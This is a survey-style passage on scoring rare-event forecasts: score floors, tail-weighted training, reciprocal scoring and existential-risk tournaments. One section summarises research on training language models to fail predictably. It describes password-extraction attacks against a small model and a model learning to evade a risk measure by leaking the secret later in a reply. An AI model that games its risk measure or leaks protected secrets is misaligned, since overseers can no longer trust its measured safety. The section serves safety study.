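Many developers limit the log score's infinite penalty during training, but some limits reward dishonest forecasts. When Ye and colleagues trained with a log reward, they raised the probability given to the actual outcome to 0.1% if it was lower. They point out that this makes the score improper. Suppose the chance of a flood is 0.05%. An honest forecast has an expected penalty of 0.00395, while a forecast of zero has an expected penalty of 0.00345. Both forecasts get a penalty of 6.9 if a flood comes, because the floor raises both to 0.1%, but the forecast of zero has no penalty on dry days.

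The problem extends above the floor, because reporting zero earns a better expected score than reporting an honest estimate for any probability below about 0.27%, almost three times the floor. Training on this score therefore rewards a model for calling all such risks impossible. Ye and colleagues used the Brier score for their main model, so only their comparison runs had this flaw.

Before scoring, Turtel and colleagues raised the forecast itself to 0.1% if it was lower, which also changes the penalty on dry days. This keeps the score proper, but as with any score that has a limited range, the model has no reason to distinguish between probabilities outside that range.

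Either kind of floor also stops the model from learning from its worst misses. Suppose the eight answers to a question range from 0.01% to 0.09%, and the event happens. The plain log score would penalise the lowest answer by 9.2 and the highest by 7.0, so training would favour higher forecasts. With a floor of 0.1%, every answer gets the same penalty of 6.9, so the model learns nothing from the question.

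A developer who needs a floor should apply it to the forecast and set it below every user's decision threshold, as in an evaluation. A beta score concentrated on very low thresholds may be a better choice, because beta scores with positive parameters have a finite maximum penalty and don't need a floor.

### Training wind forecasts for the tail

Wessel and colleagues tried two ways of emphasizing extremes when training models to forecast quantities. They forecast wind speeds at 124 UK weather stations three days ahead, training on data from April 2019 to December 2020 and testing on the following 15 months. They counted winds above 12.5 metres per second as extreme. About 2.5% of the training observations were this strong, or roughly nine days a year at an average station.

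They started from the ordinary CRPS and added one of two terms. The first was a multiple of the threshold-weighted CRPS above 12.5 metres per second. The sum is still strictly proper, but gives thresholds in the tail more weight than other thresholds. The second was a penalty for failing the tail calibration check, applied to both the predicted frequency and the predicted strength of extreme winds.

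The calibration penalty is not a proper score. A forecast equal to the true distribution has no systematic tail miscalibration, so the penalty does no harm if the model can represent that distribution and has enough data. Otherwise, the penalty can make forecasts better calibrated but less informative.

The researchers tested a standard statistical formula, a neural network that predicts the same type of distribution, and a generative neural network that samples possible wind speeds. The table shows the change relative to training on the CRPS alone when both added terms are multiplied by 5. For the neural networks, the figures are averages over 100 training runs.

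| Model | Added term | CRPS | Weighted CRPS | Overall miscalibration | Tail miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Weighted score | 0.1% worse | 0.1% better | 14% worse | 45% better |
| Formula | Tail penalty | 4.8% worse | 1.2% worse | 187% worse | 65% better |
| Neural network | Weighted score | 0.1% worse | 0.3% better | 10% better | 49% better |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 0.1% worse | 0.7% worse | 16% worse | 2% better |
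| Generative network | Weighted score | 0.2% worse | 0.4% better | 1% better | 49% better |
| Generative network | Tail penalty | 1.0% worse | 2.0% worse | 42% worse | 57% better |

The weighted score seems the better choice. It removed nearly half of the tail miscalibration in all three models and made the ordinary CRPS at most 0.2% worse. The tail penalty removed more in two of the models, but it did more harm to forecasts of common wind speeds and also worsened the weighted CRPS every time. The 187% figure overstates the harm because the formula was well calibrated overall to begin with. In absolute terms, its tail calibration improved more than its overall calibration worsened.

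Even training with the weighted score improved the weighted CRPS by less than half a percent. The predicted probabilities of strong winds became more reliable, but the forecasts were hardly more accurate.

Penalising only errors in how strong the extreme winds would be, and ignoring how often they came, did much more damage. The severity forecasts improved, but every other measure became far worse. The researchers compare this to the forecaster's dilemma.

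Each network was trained 100 times with only the random elements changed, and all the runs had nearly the same CRPS. Yet some of the ordinary neural networks were reasonably calibrated in the tail while others were badly wrong. A developer who trains one network and checks only its CRPS could therefore get a badly calibrated tail without noticing. Both added terms made the runs much more alike. The tail penalty helped most where the original network was worst and slightly harmed some that were already good, so its average gain for the ordinary network was only 2%.

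### Training a model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast

The work described so far trains the forecaster. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, instead train the system whose failures are being forecast. They build on the method of Jones and colleagues, which extrapolates from the riskiest test queries to a much larger set. That method can underestimate risk if the test misses a rare, dangerous kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on eleven language models using real user prompts marked as toxic, and for every model it underestimated the highest chance of a response beginning with an offensive word.

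Their training repeats the following steps:

1. Take a large set of prompts and split it at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for actual use.
2. Measure how close the model comes to failing on the prompts.
3. Use the riskiest prompts in the test set to forecast the highest risks in the large set.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the squared error of that forecast, while limiting changes to its ordinary behaviour.

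Without a further safeguard, training can make the model more predictable by making it more dangerous. In one trial, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to more than 50%. The main method therefore uses only corrections that would lower a prompt's risk.

In one experiment, the researchers told a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, to keep a password secret, and then tried to extract it. About one prompt in 300 was an attack optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no such attacks, while the large set of 891 usually contained at least one. Training with the method on 33 passwords reduced the squared forecast error on seven new passwords about 60-fold. Ordinary safety training and a statistical correction to the forecasts each reduced it less than sixfold.

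The highest chance of a leak also fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, as it did with ordinary safety training. At that level the forecast's accuracy hardly matters, so the 60-fold improvement overstates the practical gain.

The method's advantage was less clear in a second experiment, in which an agent had to cross a grid without falling into traps. The method reduced the squared error 14-fold, while simply training the agent to perform better reduced it 15-fold. Adding a statistical correction to both raised the reductions to 52-fold and 26-fold, respectively.

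A gentler version of the method is a better test of whether training can improve the forecast without greatly changing the model. It discourages any prompt's risk from rising above its original level and limits changes to the spread of the highest risks. On the toxic prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, with improvements in 33 of 40 new sets. In a harder version of the password game, it reduced the error by a factor of 4.4, and the highest chance of a leak fell by 2.6 orders of magnitude, compared with 44.5 under the main method.

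Training against a measure of risk can also teach a model to fail in ways that the measure doesn't detect. The password score was based only on the first word fragment of the reply, so a model could have improved its score by leaking the password later. The researchers checked for this by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a larger model. The model leaked the password in 388 of them before training, including 170 after the first fragment, and in none after training.

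Schwarzer and Niekum trained only models with at most 8 billion parameters and tested them only on new prompts of the kinds used in training. The method also needs a large set of prompts that already includes the dangerous kinds. If a kind of attack is missing from both the training and the test, the forecast can still be far too low.

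## Scoring forecasts of catastrophes that may never be resolved

The methods so far all score forecasts against outcomes. This doesn't work well for a forecast of human extinction, because if extinction happens, nobody is left to score the forecast, and if it doesn't, people learn very little about whether the forecast probability was too high.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, and 3% among AI experts. Suppose someone starts with even odds on which figure is right, and humanity survives to 2100. The chance of survival was 99.62% under the lower figure and 97% under the higher one, so the odds move to 99.62/97, or 1.03 to 1, in favor of the lower figure. Reaching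 20 to 1 would take about 112 periods like this, or nearly 9,000 years.

A prize for accuracy worsens the problem, because only survivors can collect it. This is equivalent to weighting outcomes and giving extinction a weight of zero. A forecaster who cares only about the prize does best by reporting zero risk, whatever they believe.

### Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Reciprocal scoring replaces the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a version in which organisers divide forecasters with strong records into two independent groups. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median, so the scores are ready within days.

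The method assumes that careful people who can't confer will agree mainly because their estimates are all closer to the truth. In the paper's model, each forecaster puts in effort to obtain a noisy but unbiased estimate of the right answer. That estimate is also their best guess of what the others will report, so reporting it honestly gives them the best expected score.

If the estimates share a bias, the argument fails. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.3%, but both groups rely on the same flawed model, whose estimate is ten times too high, so the other group's median is 3%. The table gives squared distances in percentage points.

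| Forecaster | Report | Reciprocal penalty (distance from 3%) | Actual error (distance from 0.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the flawed model | 3% | 0 | 7.3 |
| Spots the flaw | 0.3% | 7.3 | 0 |
| Adds a mistake of their own | 6% | 9.0 | 32.5 |

The score penalises a mistake that one forecaster makes alone but not one that forecasters share, and it also penalises the only forecaster who is right. If that forecaster thinks the other group has a 50% chance of finding the flaw too, the best report is 1.65%, halfway between the two figures.

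Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of discovering a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. A large team helps with finding an obscure news article, but much less with noticing a bias that everyone has, because the members' chances of noticing it are not independent.

Forecasters might also agree without doing the work. In another of the paper's examples, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century. They win the same prize if they all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. If they know that at least one of them always works hard, and expect hard work to lead everyone to the same answer, only the last of these outcomes is stable. Friends on opposite teams could still collude, so organisers need to keep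 team membership anonymous.

The researchers tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities about four weeks ahead, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices. Some competed for prizes for accuracy, some competed for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (the reciprocal group), and the rest entered a random draw. On the main measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the random-draw group. On a second measure, which used the whole range of each forecast, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group, at −0.51 against −0.61.

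This is good evidence that people will work to predict a well-informed panel. But the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy on questions that would soon resolve. Neither group has that incentive when forecasting extinction, so the experiment doesn't test whether two groups that score only each other will stay accurate.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a later design that relies less on guessing what strangers think. It notes that simply paying people to agree brings out only what they all already know. In the proposed market, forecasters report one at a time and see every earlier report. After each report, the market has a fixed probability of closing. The last few forecasters get a flat fee, and the others earn money for moving the forecast towards the final one.

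The final forecaster has the most information, so their report is a reasonable substitute for the truth. Anyone who expects the final forecaster to say 2% should already believe 2%, so honest reporting is an equilibrium. The proof requires perfectly rational forecasters who share a starting belief and have independent information. If that starting belief comes from a flawed model, the market has the same weakness as before.

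### Short-run questions and smaller disasters

Another approach is to find questions that resolve soon and whose answers should change the long-run estimate. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe a 3% chance, and thinks evaluators will find a certain dangerous capability by 2030 in 80% of the futures that lead to catastrophe and in 40% of the others. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster's estimate should rise to 5.8% if evaluators find the capability and fall to 1.0% if they don't. We can score the forecast about 2030 in the usual way. But we can't use scores to check how far the estimate should move, because the 80% is a judgment about futures nobody has seen.

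Good questions of this kind are hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an eight-week search in 2023 by 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics. At the end, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the sceptics. One of the best questions they found was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous capabilities such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants estimated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups on average.

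A question does not serve this purpose if both sides expect the same answer. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, reports that many of the tournament's short-run questions had this problem.

An evaluator can also score many smaller disasters together. They could find 112 independent risks, such as dam failures in different countries, each of which one forecaster puts at 0.38% and another at 3%, instead of waiting 112 periods. If none happens in a single period, the odds reach 20 to 1 in favour of the lower forecasts. Applying this result to extinction assumes that people who judge small disasters well also judge unprecedented ones well, and the pooled score can't test that assumption.

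Evaluators can test forecasts of rare events in simulated worlds, where they know the true probabilities. Morris describes plans to test top forecasters this way. The SimCity test described earlier did something similar with language models, which greatly exaggerated the chances of rare events.

### Checking whether forecasts contradict each other

An evaluator can check immediately whether a forecaster's probabilities are coherent. For example, extinction by 2050 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100. Coherence can also connect a forecast that nobody can score to one that will resolve. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction caused by AI by 2100 a 0.225% chance, but a 1% chance if artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. They can then give AGI by 2070 at most a 22.5% chance, because 22.5% of 1% is 0.225%. Both figures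 are medians for the superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament, the first from their tournament forecasts and the second from the survey. Group medians need not be coherent with each other, but an individual who gives both figures has committed to a forecast about AGI that others can check.

Forecasts can pass coherence checks and still be wrong. In the tournament, both groups' medians for human extinction caused by AI rise with the time horizon and stay below their medians for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity. Both groups' forecasts therefore pass these checks, although their extinction medians for 2100 differ eightfold.

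In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) applied ten coherence checks to forecasts from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured the size of each contradiction by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. On questions that had already resolved, the more coherent models tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, but other checks were little help in predicting the scores.

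The team then adjusted a model's forecasts to remove contradictions. This improved coherence on the targeted checks but not on others, and it didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Coherence may therefore help compare models that nobody has optimised for it, but it seems a poor training target. The team also published 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, so researchers can eventually test whether coherence predicts accuracy over several years.

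The paper's pass mark is too lenient for very rare events. A model passes if the trader's guaranteed profit is below 0.01, which is roughly the profit when the model gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite 60%. Suppose a model puts the chance of extinction at one in a million but the chance of survival at 99.9%, which implies an extinction risk of one in 1,000. The two risks differ by a factor of 1,000, but the profit under the paper's formula is only 0.0009, so the model passes. An evaluator interested in catastrophes should also check the ratio between the two risks.

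There seems to be no comparable published test of reciprocal scoring on language models. Shared errors would be a particular concern, because many models learn from similar text, and copies of one model would agree closely even when they were wrong.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament is the main trial of reciprocal scoring on extinction. From June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts forecast individually, then in teams, and tried to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar describes the incentives in an account written with the institute. For questions about years after 2030, participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say. The reciprocal score rewarded the accuracy of those predictions, and good written explanations could win further prizes. The score therefore gave participants a reason to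 understand other people's views but did not directly reward honest forecasts of their own.

The table shows the median forecasts for AI causing extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the top fifth on reciprocal score (16) | 0.0001% | 0.002% | 0.088% |
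| AI experts in the top fifth on reciprocal score (5) | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 0.24% |

In both groups, the participants with the best reciprocal scores gave much lower estimates for 2100. If people who predict others well also tend to predict the world well, this is a reason to favour the lower estimates. But the two groups predicted the experts' views equally well, and superforecasters scored higher overall only because they predicted one another better. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasting together for years, so their advantage may come from familiarity.

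Months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views as the risk of embarrassing feedback fell. It also reports that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. That error would lower their reciprocal scores whether or not their worries were justified.

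The way organisers ask the question may matter too. A reader of the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that, in an accompanying survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. An institute employee replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less susceptible, but nobody had tested this.

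### What the short-run results reveal

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute analysed them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

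Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more severely:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

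These four outcomes all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models. They would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1 if they were independent, but by only about 3 to 1 if they count as one piece of evidence.

Even the higher ratio would be weak evidence about extinction, because the two sides disagree mainly about what advanced AI will do. In the 2023 study, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%, yet their estimates of catastrophe differed by a factor of more than 150. Faster progress than expected should raise the superforecasters' estimates somewhat, since their median was more than four times as high assuming AGI arrives by 2070, though still only 1%.

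The institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy correlated with their estimates of long-run risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. The results weaken the case for trusting superforecasters over experts because of their track record, but they don't show that the experts' 3% is closer to the truth.

### Should governments use these probabilities?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on these estimates. For burdensome restrictions to be legitimate, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, they say a government owes the public an explanation that reasonable people can accept. A probability estimate can be supported by past cases, a reliable theory, or the forecaster's record. Estimates of asteroid risk have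 the first two, because scientists can use physics to extrapolate from thousands of small impacts. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI have neither, so only the forecaster's record can support them.

They then argue that you can't tell from a record whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, distinguishing the two would take about 100 million forecasts under the log score and a trillion under the Brier score.

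Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, so chance differences between their questions outweigh the difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, the better forecaster has a 95% chance of being ahead under the log score after about 140,000 questions. If every question has a true probability below 1%, about 1,400 are enough. Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. When a forecaster gives 1% to events with a one in a million chance, about 300 independent questions on which nothing happens put the odds at 20 to 1 against the forecaster. Exaggeration is detectable in principle, but Narayanan and Kapoor are right that skill on those questions may not carry over to an event as unusual as human extinction caused by AI.

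They also don't think reciprocal scoring solves the problem. It assumes that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth, which is doubtful when there is little evidence to find. Now that the tournament's medians are public, future participants can also score well by staying near them. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to become AI safety researchers or forecasters.

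Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) make the best case for these forecasts in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They argue that judgments about existential risks enter policy debates anyway, with very little quality control. Refusing to measure those judgments leaves influence to whoever argues most confidently. They accept that reciprocal scores are imperfect, and would trust them only where the scores reduce noise or bias, or help predict outcomes that people can check. Their case doesn't depend on anyone seeing decades ahead, since better warnings one to five years in advance could still save many lives.

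Morris adds that distrust of small probabilities can support more caution as well as less. If forecasters can't tell a risk of 0.001% from one of 0.000001%, some advocates of precaution would treat both as 0.001%. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay similarly objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident in their belief that restricting AI would increase it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the essay that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict people's freedom, and they recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

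How much of this dispute a government has to settle depends on the level of risk at which a precaution becomes worth taking. Both groups' medians justify a precaution worth taking at any risk above 0.1%, and neither justifies one that requires a risk above 10%. If the government relies on the medians, the choice of group matters only for thresholds between 0.38% and 3%. But individual forecasts differed much more than the medians. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero, and a quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, so whether many costly policies are justified still depends on whom the government believes.
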